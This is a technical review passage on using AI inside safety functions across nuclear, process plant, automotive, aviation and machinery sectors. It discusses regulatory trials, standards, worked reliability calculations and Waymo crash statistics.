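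ONR also acknowledges that the participants worked from limited information, that the project partners had little time to comment on the report, and that the short schedule made it harder for suppliers and other experts to join. The limited supplier input is a notable gap because an operator that buys its AI may need test results and training data that the supplier regards as confidential. ONR expects operators to know enough to judge what they are buying, and says such knowledge is currently scarce in the sector.

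Participants may have disagreed more than the report shows, because ONR does not attribute technical opinions to individual organisations or record any dissent. One of the project's stated aims was to accelerate the use of AI, which could have made outright rejection less likely. Before the 2023 pilot, Britain's Civil Aviation Authority warned the organisers that many applications fail in its sandboxes, but ONR reports no such failure among the 2026 examples.

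When ONR announced the 2026 report, it went further than the report's findings by telling the public that the project had "demonstrated" that a wider range of AI uses can be pursued safely within the existing framework. Workshops about unfinished designs cannot demonstrate that, especially when one design had no training data. They are better for identifying questions that an operator will have to answer, such as who examines the cleared films and whether the gamma detector scans the remaining waste. Trials may have produced some answers by early 2027, when ONR plans to review progress with its partners.

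## How process plants and other workplaces have judged it

Britain's nuclear regulators examined a few proposals in detail before anyone used them. In other workplaces, companies already use AI around safety functions, and possibly inside them, but outsiders know little about each case. The evidence is a list of uses collected by the HSE, some official guidance, the opinions of a few experienced engineers, and one design described in enough detail to check.

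### What workplaces report

*Understanding How Industry Uses AI in HSE-Regulated Sectors* (Chambers, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) describes 247 uses of AI in 14 sectors. HSE staff contributed examples they knew of. An anonymous survey, run mainly on LinkedIn from August to November 2024, produced 150 of the uses. Respondents answered seven open questions, including what the AI did, what could go wrong and how they made sure it was reliable. The researchers removed 47 entries that were duplicates, complaints about AI or wishes for the future.

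They then used a language-processing model to sort the descriptions into four areas:

| Area | Uses | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health and safety management | 64 | 25.9% | Drafting risk assessments, analysing accident reports |
| Control of plant and equipment | 52 | 21.0% | Driverless quarry vehicles, warehouse robots |
| Occupational monitoring | 40 | 16.2% | Checking for protective equipment on camera, detecting tired drivers |
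| Maintenance | 9 | 3.6% | Predicting equipment failures |
| Other | 82 | 33.2% | No close match to any area |

About a fifth of the uses therefore involve control of equipment, but this figure is rough. The model put 84 of a sample of 100 descriptions in the right area. Most of those it misclassified covered several uses and were put under "Other", so the true number of control uses may be higher. But the control category also includes analysis of process data, which need not control anything.

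Under a finer classification, the most common use was drafting safety documents, which made up a quarter of the total. The most examples came from transport, construction and manufacturing. Many also came from the chemical industry, but the list describes workplaces in general much better than it describes process plants.

### Uses close to a safety function

Chambers and colleagues recorded whether a system gave advice or controlled something, but not whether safety depended on it. Some of their examples could be direct roles, such as an AI system that stops the bin lift on a refuse lorry from operating while a worker is in the danger zone. If nothing else would stop the lift, the AI carries out a safety function and is at usage level A1 in TR 5469. If the crew already has to hold down a button from a position with a clear view of the lift, and this provides all the required risk reduction,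 the AI is at level C.

Another system sets fill limits in a process plant and monitors for overpressure. It is at level C if the limits go only to the ordinary control system, and at level A1 if the shutdown system acts on them. The descriptions are too short to determine the level in either case. Still, the bin lift is a good reason not to assume that workplaces keep AI outside their safety functions, even though most published advice is to do so.

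Buyers may also not know what type of AI a system uses. For nearly a quarter of the computer vision uses, the type of AI was recorded as "don't know". A buyer who does not know that a camera system contains a neural network has probably not asked how often it fails to detect a person.

Respondents named many controls, including human approval of safety-critical outputs, staff training, testing before use, performance monitoring, audits, automatic shutdown and parallel safety systems without AI. Chambers and colleagues do not count how many respondents named each control, or match the controls to the uses. This is a serious gap, because a control that suits one use can be worthless for another. For example, human approval can work for a risk assessment, which a manager can take a day to review, but it is too slow to stop a bin lift before it reaches someone.

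One respondent uses the language model GPT-4 to write safety documents and claims an accuracy above 90 per cent. Managers check the documents, and the company does not use the model for high-risk operations. The published entry does not explain what the 90 per cent measures. If it is the share of correct statements, a document with 50 statements could contain up to five mistakes. *Artificial Intelligence and Process Safety*, a post in a process safety newsletter, suggests asking whether the engineer would sign such a document knowing that an investigator would review it after an accident. This test makes clear who is responsible, but an engineer can still sign a document in good faith when it leaves out a hazard.

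The respondents chose to take part, described their own systems and varied widely in what they knew about AI. Chambers and colleagues call the results indicative and warn that some may already be out of date. They report the risks that respondents foresaw, such as over-reliance, but give no failure rates or accident figures, so the study is evidence of what companies use but not of how safely those systems work.

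### What official guidance asks for

HSE treats direct and indirect roles alike. Employers must assess the risks of any AI use that affects health and safety at work, and reduce them so far as is reasonably practicable. Most health and safety law sets goals, as nuclear regulation does, so it doesn't specifically ban AI in safety functions or exempt a tool because the supplier calls it advisory.

Security agencies have been more specific about language models. In *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partners in six other countries give advice on AI in operational technology, the computer systems that monitor and control physical equipment. They write that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", because it may not be reliable enough to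 make critical decisions independently and can produce plausible but false information.

This warning is narrower than a ban on AI in safety functions. A small model that reads four sensors and outputs "open" or "close" cannot invent a maintenance record, as a language model can. In a table of AI uses, CISA also mentions industrial controllers that run small trained models for tasks such as "maintaining a known safe state", which is what many safety functions do. CISA does not say whether anyone relies on these models for safety or how engineers have assured them, so the entry is not an endorsement. But it suggests that learned models may already be closer to safety functions than the warning about language models implies.

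The agencies also define AI more broadly than most engineers would. Their definition includes some conventional safety instrumented systems and ladder logic, the traditional way of programming industrial controllers, although their advice is mainly about machine learning. Someone who says AI already runs safety systems could therefore mean a system as conventional as the pressure vessel's fixed limit of 3.75 bar.

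CISA recommends limiting AI's control of equipment without a person in the loop and setting thresholds at which the plant returns to non-AI systems. It also recommends adding the AI's possible failures to existing functional safety procedures. Where possible, it advises plants to send data out of the control network without giving the AI a permanent connection back in. That makes it harder for an attacker to reach the shutdown system through the AI, but operators can still act on bad advice from the AI.

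CISA's example shows how easily an analyst can overlook such effects. A fictional company wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. The only risk the company lists is that staff might replace equipment too early. It omits the opposite error, in which the AI misses a coming failure and staff postpone maintenance. If the generator supplies emergency power, this error matters much more to safety. The company sets exact targets for reducing downtime (25 per cent) and maintenance costs (15 per cent), but asks only for "reliable" detection of failures.

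The advice is voluntary. Security and intelligence agencies wrote it with contributions from BP, Australian infrastructure operators and several technology companies, most of which sell cybersecurity products. It is good evidence that officials are concerned about language models, but weaker evidence of how process safety engineers would judge a particular function.

### Authority and protection layers

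Koelemij (2026), a consultant with more than 45 years in process automation, argues in *Why Protecting the AI Is Not the Same as Protecting the Process* that risk comes from an AI's authority, meaning what it is allowed to change, rather than its capability. An AI that understands a reactor cannot overheat it unless someone lets it influence the reactor. Koelemij describes authority as ranging from planning and recommendations, through coordinating process units and shaping how alarms are handled, to changing setpoints and control actions. The further an AI is along this range, the fewer steps there are between a wrong output and a physical effect.

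He accepts AI that optimises, advises and coordinates, provided people can limit, monitor and override it. He would not let it change trip settings or shutdown logic, suppress a safety function or bypass a safeguard. He says protection layers should be deterministic, independently validated and separate from the AI. He reasons that process safety engineers expect every operator, controller and sensor to be wrong eventually, so they do not let a controller be its own last line of defence.

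This is a strong reason to separate the system that optimises a process from the system that protects it, but it does not rule out a second, independent AI inside the protective system. To exclude that, Koelemij also claims that probabilistic, adaptive or opaque behaviour is extremely difficult to justify in a protective role. A frozen network can be deterministic, so requiring determinism would not exclude it. Independent validation is harder for opaque AI to meet, so his conclusion depends on the same lack of evidence as the general argument against opaque AI in safety functions.

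Authority is also an incomplete measure of danger because the direction in which an AI can act matters. Suppose an AI can close the vessel's shutdown valve early but cannot hold it open. It has authority over safety equipment, but its mistakes cause lost production and extra restarts, not a missed shutdown. An AI that only advises can do more harm if it attributes a genuine alarm to a faulty sensor and operators believe it. Koelemij acknowledges that advice influences action, so an analyst who follows his approach has to consider how people use the AI's output as well as what the software can change.

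His most useful addition is the possibility of deliberate manipulation. An attacker who corrupts an AI's data or objective can make it recommend small changes that each look reasonable. Take the version of the vessel with a relief valve and a single shutdown valve that staff test monthly. Under Goteti's assumptions, its target is no more than one fatal explosion in 100,000 years. The attacker makes the AI recommend a higher pressure, which doubles the demands on the shutdown function, and a longer interval between tests:

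| Change | Average interval between explosions |
|---|---|
| None | 216,000 years |
| Twice as many demands | 108,000 years |
| Tests every two months | 108,000 years |
| Both changes | 54,000 years |

The vessel meets its target after either change alone but not after both. Two engineers could each approve one change and be right about the one they reviewed. Calculations based on independent failures do not account for this, because they treat coincidences as chance events, and an attacker can arrange them.

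### Lundteigen's extra lifecycle steps

Lundteigen, in her part of the 2024 slides by Myklebust and colleagues, does not exclude AI from safety loops. She expects it there only in rare cases, where a plant wants the system to act more autonomously. For those cases she adds steps to the IEC 61511 lifecycle, which runs from hazard analysis to decommissioning:

1. Decide what the AI will do and how autonomously.
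2. Analyse the risks it introduces.
3. Specify the requirements for its task.
4. Prepare the data, then train, validate and test the model.
5. Build the model into an architecture designed to tolerate its faults.
6. Monitor its inputs for drift and its outputs for declining performance.
7. Decide when to retrain it, and return to the appropriate earlier step.

Existing functional safety standards do not cover these steps, although Lundteigen thinks some IEC 61508 methods may be relevant. The last two would change daily work the most. A plant can test a conventional safety loop at fixed intervals, but it would need staff who can monitor a learned model throughout its life and validate each new version. The cost of this staff could keep such systems rare even if the technology improves.

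She also leaves open how to divide the work between IEC 61508, which manufacturers use to develop products, and IEC 61511, which plants use to apply them. This is a problem for a model that has to learn from one plant's data. A manufacturer can develop a conventional logic solver once and sell it to 1,000 plants. But if the model depends on the vessel's particular feedstock and sensors, the manufacturer cannot finish validating it before delivery, and the plant may have nobody qualified to do so.

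Lundteigen prefers uses of AI outside the loop, such as classifying failure records, but these can still affect a SIL. Suppose the AI classifies half of the shutdown valve's dangerous failures as harmless. Engineers would then estimate that the valve fails dangerously once in 20 years instead of once in 10. For the loop with one valve and yearly tests, they would calculate a PFD of about 0.03 when the true figure is nearly 0.056. To catch this, an engineer should regularly check a sample of the records that the AI marked as harmless.

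### Tolerating failure and the cost of waiting

Christian Agrell, programme director for AI research at the assurance company DNV, argues that industry cannot wait for AI to become faultless. In a 2026 opinion piece in Digi.no, *Vi må bygge systemer som tåler at KI feiler* ("We must build systems that tolerate AI failing"), he says engineers can judge a particular use without understanding every calculation. They can test the AI under difficult conditions, find out where it fails and analyse the consequences.

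Agrell's example is an autonomous ship that misreads its surroundings and chooses a course that increases the risk of collision. The rest of the system has to detect the mistake and intervene in time. He lists independent monitoring, fixed limits the AI cannot exceed, human override of critical decisions and automatic intervention as ways to do this.

Fixed limits would work well for the ship's speed or for keeping it out of shallow water. Preventing a collision is harder, because the monitor also has to detect the other vessel. Koelemij would insist on protection without AI, but Agrell requires only that the monitoring be independent. Engineers who follow Agrell's advice could therefore end up with a second AI to assure.

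The risk of waiting that Agrell describes is mainly commercial. He warns that Norwegian companies could fall behind competitors that use AI to make better products and operate more efficiently. This is a reason to develop AI, but it does not show that leaving AI out of a safety function makes anyone less safe.

In an October 2025 message to a system safety mailing list, Kindermann wrote that an engineer who had to defend using AI in safety today would have to explain why they took the risk. In the future, an engineer might instead have to explain why they did not use AI that would have prevented an accident. He added that some people say that time will never come, while others think it has already come, perhaps for applications with simpler inputs than a self-driving car's.

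British law could allow this shift without a new rule, because the duty to reduce risk so far as is reasonably practicable applies to every technology. If an affordable camera system reliably stopped bin lifts when workers were in danger, a company that had not installed one might have to justify that decision after an accident. HSE does not say that any AI system has reached this point. Even if one had, that would be a reason to add it to existing protection, not to remove protection that already works.

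### The hydrogen-leak design

The hydrogen refuelling design by Flehmig and colleagues, which keeps the emergency shutdown independent of the AI, is of the kind that Koelemij recommends. The AI works as follows:

1. A leak begins, as far as the AI is concerned, when any of 29 sensors reads more than 0.9 per cent hydrogen.
2. Seven small neural networks estimate how fast the gas is escaping. The AI averages their estimates and fixes the result after ten seconds.
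3. A second model, called a Gaussian process, uses this leak rate to forecast the concentration at any point in the space. It also gives a range for each forecast.
4. A display tells operators whether the forecast is below, approaching or reaching the flammable limit of about 4 per cent.

The data came from 22 experiments in a channel 5.8 metres long and ten computer simulations. Six of the simulations reproduced real experiments, so the data covered only 26 different leaks. Flehmig and colleagues kept four experiments for the final test of the forecasting model. The main results were:

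| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Average error in the leak rate | 0.052 grams a second |
| Average error in the forecast, given the true leak rate | 1.8 percentage points |
| Average error in the forecast, using the estimated leak rate | 2.5 percentage points |
| Readings that fell within the 95% range | 99% |
| Average width of the 95% range | 12.8 percentage points |

The leak rates in the experiments ranged from 0.04 to 1.27 grams a second, and the sensors are accurate to about one percentage point. Forecasts made with the true leak rate are therefore fairly close to what anyone could measure.

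These averages do not show whether operators would get a useful warning. The readings used in the final test averaged 10 per cent gas, well above the level at which the shutdown should have acted. Flehmig and colleagues do not report the results that would matter most for an early-warning system: how many seconds of warning the AI gives before the gas reaches 4 per cent, and how often it wrongly predicts that the gas will stay below that level.

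The ranges have a similar problem. They are cautious, which is better than being too narrow, but their average width is more than three times the flammable limit. Unless they are narrower at low concentrations, many will include both safe and flammable concentrations and give operators little guidance. The ranges also leave out errors in the estimated leak rate, because the second model treats the estimate as exact.

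Operators who act on the forecasts change the demands on the shutdown, which is why level C fits the AI better than the level D that Flehmig and colleagues give it. Suppose there is one leak a year and operators without AI stop 80 per cent of leaks before the gas reaches 4 per cent. The shutdown then faces 0.2 demands a year. With the AI, operators stop 90 per cent of ordinary leaks, but falsely reassuring forecasts lead them to miss all of the largest leaks, which make up a tenth of the total. The shutdown now faces 0.19 demands a year:

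0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.19

The total has hardly changed, but large leaks now cause 0.1 demands a year instead of 0.02. An analyst who looked only at the total would miss a fivefold increase in the leaks that leave the shutdown the least time to act.

A level C classification would require engineers to freeze the seven networks and the forecasting model, and to establish whether suitable methods exist to assure them.

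Flehmig and colleagues call their results a proof of concept and propose manual supervision for leaks above 1.0 gram a second, where they had little data. However, the AI severely underestimates leaks of that size, so its estimate may never reach the threshold. A simple rule based on raw sensor readings, such as how quickly the highest one is rising, would be a safer way to decide when operators should stop relying on the forecast.

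## Sectors that do put AI inside safety functions

The designers of the hydrogen system could keep AI out of the shutdown because gas sensors and a fixed limit already did that job. Developers of driverless cars have no equivalent, because a car has to brake for pedestrians but not for shadows, and no conventional method recognises pedestrians as well as a learned model. The model's output therefore helps determine when the car brakes, which is a direct role (usage level A1 in TR 5469).

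A car that stops in fast traffic may be hit from behind, so engineers cannot set the model to brake whenever a detection is uncertain. They have to keep both missed pedestrians and false alarms rare.

### How three standards divide the argument

Suppose a car hits someone pushing a bicycle across an unlit road. Three standards cover different causes of the accident:

| Possible cause | Standard |
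|---|---|
| A damaged memory chip corrupted the camera image | ISO 26262, on faults in electrical and electronic systems |
| Every part worked as specified, but the camera could not pick out a dark figure against headlights | ISO 21448, on insufficient performance without a fault |
| The training data contained almost nobody pushing a bicycle | ISO/PAS 8800, on AI elements, alongside ISO 21448 |

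Under ISO 26262, engineers rate a hazard by how severe the harm would be (S1 to S3), how often drivers meet the situation (exposure, E1 to E4) and how hard it is to control (C1 to C3). The rating table in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) is equivalent to adding the three numbers. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, the highest automotive safety integrity level, and totals of 9, 8 and 7 give ASIL C, B and A. Anything lower is rated "quality management" (QM), meaning ordinary development practice is enough.

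Abbaspour and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm warn that some people take a QM rating as proof that a component cannot cause harm. Their example is hands-off driving, in which the car steers itself on suitable roads while the driver remains responsible. An AI perception system checks the lane markings and the shape of the road before allowing hands-off driving. If it accepts an unsuitable road, the driver may let go of the wheel when the car still needs the driver to steer.

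They rate this hazard S2 (severe injuries) and C2 (normally controllable), and their ISO 26262 analysis gives QM because the driver remains responsible. But in their own table, S2 and C2 give QM only if exposure is low. If drivers often met unsuitable stretches of road, the same hazard would be rated ASIL B.

Even with a QM rating, the hazard needs a further check under ISO 21448, because it can injure someone and the driver may not always be able to prevent that. Abbaspour and colleagues assume, without measuring it, that the remaining risk is too high, so they require different kinds of sensing to confirm that the car is on a suitable road. ISO/PAS 8800 complements the other two standards where a risk comes from the behaviour of an AI model. Here, developers might have to show that the training data included enough worn and missing lane markings.

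ISO 21448 also lets developers justify the remaining risk by comparison, for example by showing that the function is at least as safe as a competent human driver or removes more risk than it adds. Developers turn this criterion into targets for particular situations, such as pedestrians at night, and test against each one. IEC 61508 treats a frozen network's wrong output as a systematic failure, whereas ISO 21448 treats it as a performance limit that developers can measure. The testing is no easier, but carmakers have a recognised way to argue for an opaque component, and process engineers currently have no equivalent.

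### Waymo's crash record

Waymo runs driverless taxis in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. By June 2026 its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with police-reported crashes of human drivers in the same areas. It adjusts the human figures for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

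| Type of crash | Human drivers over the same distance | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Injury, vehicles colliding at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Injury, one vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |

The counts in the first two rows follow from Waymo's published differences and percentages. Three serious crashes is a small number, but chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The 95 per cent confidence range for a count of three extends to about nine crashes, and even nine would put the rate 85 per cent below the human rate.

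The result for intersections is especially relevant to the argument that refusing AI leaves some hazards unaddressed. In the American Automobile Association's tests, automatic emergency braking prevented no collisions of this kind. The comparison is loose because Waymo's cars replace the driver instead of assisting one, but their record suggests that a car with learned perception can avoid crashes that simpler systems do not prevent.

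The figures have several limits. Waymo publishes them itself, although they come from crash reports that US law requires, and anyone can download the data. The human benchmark excludes freeways, and none of the cities gets much snow. The benchmark includes drunk and tired drivers, so the cars may compare less well with a sober, attentive driver. Waymo does not adjust for the time of day. It also combines deaths with serious injuries, so the table cannot show whether the cars kill fewer people.

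*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) is an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers. It covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Companies report much smaller bumps than ordinary drivers do, so the researchers first judged which crashes a person would have reported to the police. On that basis, Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer crashes than human drivers and 81 per cent fewer injury crashes.

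The results for individual cities are less consistent. IIHS found 35 per cent fewer reportable crashes in San Francisco and 4 per cent more in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo reports 90 per cent fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two studies measure different outcomes over different periods, and Waymo adjusts its benchmark for location within the city, but the gap is large enough to make any single percentage doubtful. The independent IIHS result still supports the overall finding of fewer crashes.

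The IIHS analysis does not support driverless cars in general. Only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage, so IIHS could not calculate crash rates for Waymo's competitors. IIHS president David Harkey said the present reporting system was not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

The record also covers the whole car, including all its sensors and driving software, so nobody can tell from it how often the learned model misses a pedestrian. Before each software release, Waymo uses a safety case to judge whether the car is safe enough. It does not treat the record as proof of that. The 271.3 million miles span more than one release, so the newest version has a much shorter record. Even so, the data are strong evidence that a system with opaque AI in a direct role can be safer than the people it replaces.

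### Levels of AI in aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies AI by how much a person still does. EASA (2026) set out the levels in a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific regulators:

| Level | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no link to a decision |
| 1 | Assists a person, who decides |
| 2 | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight |
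| 3 | Operates with little or no human involvement at the time |

These levels describe the AI's authority, not its relation to a safety function. Aerospace journalist Thierry Dubois reported in an undated article, *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, that the first approvals might be for systems that warn pilots of a runway overrun. Such a system only gives information, so it belongs at Level 1. But if the crew depends on the warning to abandon a landing in time, a missed warning is a failure of a safety function, and the AI has a direct role.

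EASA says that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and that assurance effort should reflect how much people rely on the system. If someone independently verifies everything an AI tool produces, the tool may need no separate qualification. The language model that drafts shutdown logic is a similar case, provided the check is as thorough as EASA's wording requires.

Three EASA documents cover safety-related uses at different levels:

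| Document | Levels | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Concept Paper Issue 2, March 2024 | 1 and 2 | Guidance |
| Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, November 2025 | 1 and 2 | Proposed rules |
| Concept Paper Proposed Issue 03, June 2026 | Adds 3 | Draft guidance |

The 2025 proposal would therefore allow some AI to act automatically, as long as a person oversees it. EASA told the trade publisher Halldale, for *Navigating the Runway*, that it would at first limit how critical such systems could be and would not let them learn during operation. *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, from the drone-rules website 120magl, lists systems whose failure could be catastrophic among the exclusions.

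The proposal is not yet law. Public comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet published its responses in September, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular parts of aviation. In the meantime, EASA can use special conditions, requirements written for a particular project. Its 2023 AI Roadmap 2.0 says certification projects for AI that supports pilots and controllers were already using its guidance through such conditions.

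Level 3 is further off. The June draft, which was open for comment until 12 August, explores operations in which the human user is remote or absent (EASA, 2026). Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals even at Level 2 before 2035. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants AI limited to assistance, with humans making every decision. It considers black-box systems unsuitable for safety-critical uses. Pilots have an obvious interest in that outcome, but safety engineers share their demand for traceable behaviour in software.

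The industry's own draft standard, ED-324/ARP6983, is also limited. According to slides from August 2025 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), its first issue covers only frozen models trained on labelled examples, up to development assurance level (DAL) C. The levels run from A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for software with no effect on safety, so the draft excludes the two most critical levels, A and B. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) gives the standard's target date as December 2026.

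The limit reflects how hard it is to cover every input, which is also why researchers turned to proofs. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes how they used a tool called Reluplex to prove ten properties of early neural networks for ACAS Xu, a system that helps drones avoid other aircraft. Those networks reproduced a large table of advice that engineers had already calculated, so the right answers were known exactly. A model that looks for aircraft in camera images has no such table to be checked against.

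Another proposal in the June draft could loosen the limits. According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a personal essay on the paper's opening chapters, an AI system that makes operations safer overall could qualify for an assurance level one step lower, though never for the most catastrophic failures. This would give credit for accidents the AI prevents, much as ISO 21448 allows for cars. But the benefit depends on the AI working well, and a lower assurance level means less evidence that it does. The proposal would be easier to defend if developers had to measure the benefit first, for example by running the AI alongside existing operations without letting it act.

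### What a certificate for person detection covers

In factories, designers can usually use a laser scanner to detect people. The standard for these scanners specifies test objects by size and darkness instead of relying on the vague idea of a person, so an assessor can measure whether the scanner detects those objects.

A learned model that recognises people has no equivalent test object, and a buyer needs to know which of three things its certificate covers: the reliability of the hardware, the way the supplier developed the software, or how often the model misses a person. Machine builders usually grade safety functions by performance level (PL), from a to e. PL d allows between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures an hour, the same range as SIL 2. An assessor can calculate a hardware failure rate without testing the model on any images.

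Suppose the camera and its computer fail dangerously 5 × 10⁻⁷ times an hour, which is low enough for PL d. Suppose also that one worker an hour walks into the robot's path and the model misses one worker in 10,000. The misses alone amount to 10⁻⁴ dangerous failures an hour, which is 200 times the hardware rate and ten times the limit for SIL 1. To stay within PL d, the model could miss no more than one worker in a million. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate would take about three million representative entries without a miss.

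The certificate would also have to state the conditions of those tests. Results for standing adults in bright light are weak evidence of how well the system detects someone crouching behind a pallet. If the certificate covers only the hardware, a laser scanner still has to provide the required risk reduction.

### The Machinery Regulation and the AI Act

European law does not forbid such a product. The EU Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, requires an independent body to assess safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety functions. Makers of most machinery can declare compliance themselves. The assessment requirement also covers such a system inside a machine, even if nobody sells it separately.

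The regulation also requires that a control system with self-evolving behaviour not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space, and that it remain possible to correct the machine at all times. A fixed limit on a robot's movements could help meet the first requirement even if nobody can inspect the model that plans them.

"Self-evolving" clearly covers a model that keeps learning after installation, but it is less clear whether it covers a frozen network. A manufacturer who reads the term narrowly might still need an outside assessment. Devices that detect people are on a separate list, and their makers can do the assessment themselves only if harmonised standards cover all the relevant requirements. That condition will be difficult to meet for an AI detector while the standards for AI in safety functions are unfinished.

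The EU's AI Act treats an AI safety component as high-risk if it belongs to a product that needs an independent assessment under certain EU product laws. The Act allows high-risk systems, but their suppliers must meet requirements for risk management, data quality, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. Its list of banned AI practices does not include safety components.

Suppliers now have longer to prepare. The Council of the EU adopted a delay on 29 June 2026, as Pala (2026) reported in *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations*. The new dates, according to Matheson's *EU Parliament Approves Amendments To The AI Act* (2026), are:

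- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those in critical infrastructure
- 2 August 2028 for AI safety components in products covered by EU product law, such as lifts

Matheson, an Irish law firm, says the amendments to the AI Act carve out machinery, and Prompt Media's *UE vrea să simplifice normele privind IA* (2026) describes the aim as avoiding duplicate rules. The maker of an AI guard for a robot will therefore probably have to look first to the Machinery Regulation. Similarly, EASA builds the AI Act's requirements into aviation rules.

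Existing safety law still applies during the delay. A lift with an AI safety component, for example, has to meet the safety law for lifts whether or not the AI Act's duties have started.

### Four factors behind the different judgements

Four factors could explain why some sectors accept AI inside safety functions and others resist it: whether a conventional alternative exists, whether the equipment can reach a safe state, how often the function has to act, and how much harm one failure can do.

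| Function | Conventional alternative | Safe state | Demands | Harm from one failure | AI in a direct role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless car avoiding pedestrians | None as good | Depends on traffic | Many a day | Usually a few people | In service |
| Airliner systems | Crew and conventional equipment | Only on the ground | Varies | Possibly hundreds of people | Proposed, with limits on criticality |
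| Factory robot avoiding workers | Laser scanner | Usually a stop | Many a day | Usually one person | Legal, with independent assessment in some cases |
| Process plant shutdown | Sensor and fixed limit | Usually a closed valve | Often years apart | One person to a whole community | Widely resisted |
| Reactor protection | Conventional logic | Shutdown with continued cooling | Rare | Potentially a whole region | Not proposed in the British trials |

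Whether a sector puts AI inside a safety function seems to depend mostly on what the AI would replace. A model in the vessel's logic solver would replace a rule that anyone can check, so even a good model might add little. A model in a driverless car replaces a human driver, whose reasoning is also opaque and who has a serious crash about once every five million miles in the areas where Waymo operates. Developers can build a system that has fewer serious crashes than that but would be unacceptable in place of a pressure switch.

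Frequent demands help developers show that they have beaten the human crash rate. Given that rate, about 14 million miles without a serious crash would be enough to show with 95 per cent confidence that a car was safer than a human driver. Waymo has driven 19 times that distance. The vessel's operators will never collect comparable evidence from the plant itself. But frequent demands also expose people to mistakes sooner. The first driverless cars had to go on the road before this evidence existed, and other road users shared the risk.

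The severity of a single crash explains much of the difference between cars and aircraft. A fleet of self-driving cars can have a few serious crashes and still be safer than human drivers, but one airliner crash could outweigh years of benefit. EASA therefore has good reason to start with less critical functions. The case for treating cars leniently would be weaker if a faulty update made thousands of them fail in the same week.

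Process plants usually have a safe state, which makes a backup for AI easy to build, yet they keep AI out of their safety functions. Cars use AI in these functions even though they often lack a safe state. The likely reason is that when equipment can simply stop, conventional protection is also simple, so AI is unnecessary. Where no single action is always safe, the function needs more judgement, and a learned model is more useful.

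The alternative explanation, that some sectors are more cautious than others, fits poorly with the judgements made within each sector. EASA would allow automatic action in some functions but exclude others whose failure could be catastrophic. In workshops, British nuclear regulators found no fundamental objection to AI that reads weld images, but nobody there proposed using AI to shut down a reactor. A regulator that was simply cautious about AI would have less reason to treat these uses differently.

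The four factors do not explain everything, and with only five functions in the table, many other explanations would also fit. One is who must approve the system in advance. An aircraft system needs a regulator's approval before it flies. In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, although states such as California require permits for driverless services. Waymo could therefore put its cars into service based largely on its own safety case, which a company with the same evidence for an airliner could not do.

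Outdoor machinery would be a better test, because it is in the same sector and under the same law as factory machinery, but conventional sensors work less well outdoors. A laser scanner that works well in a factory may stop a refuse lorry's bin lift for every hedge and parked bicycle. If caution explains the differences, manufacturers should be as reluctant to use AI on the lorry as on a factory robot. HSE's list includes an AI system that stops a bin lift when a worker is in danger, which suggests they are less reluctant on the lorry, though one example is not enough to establish this.
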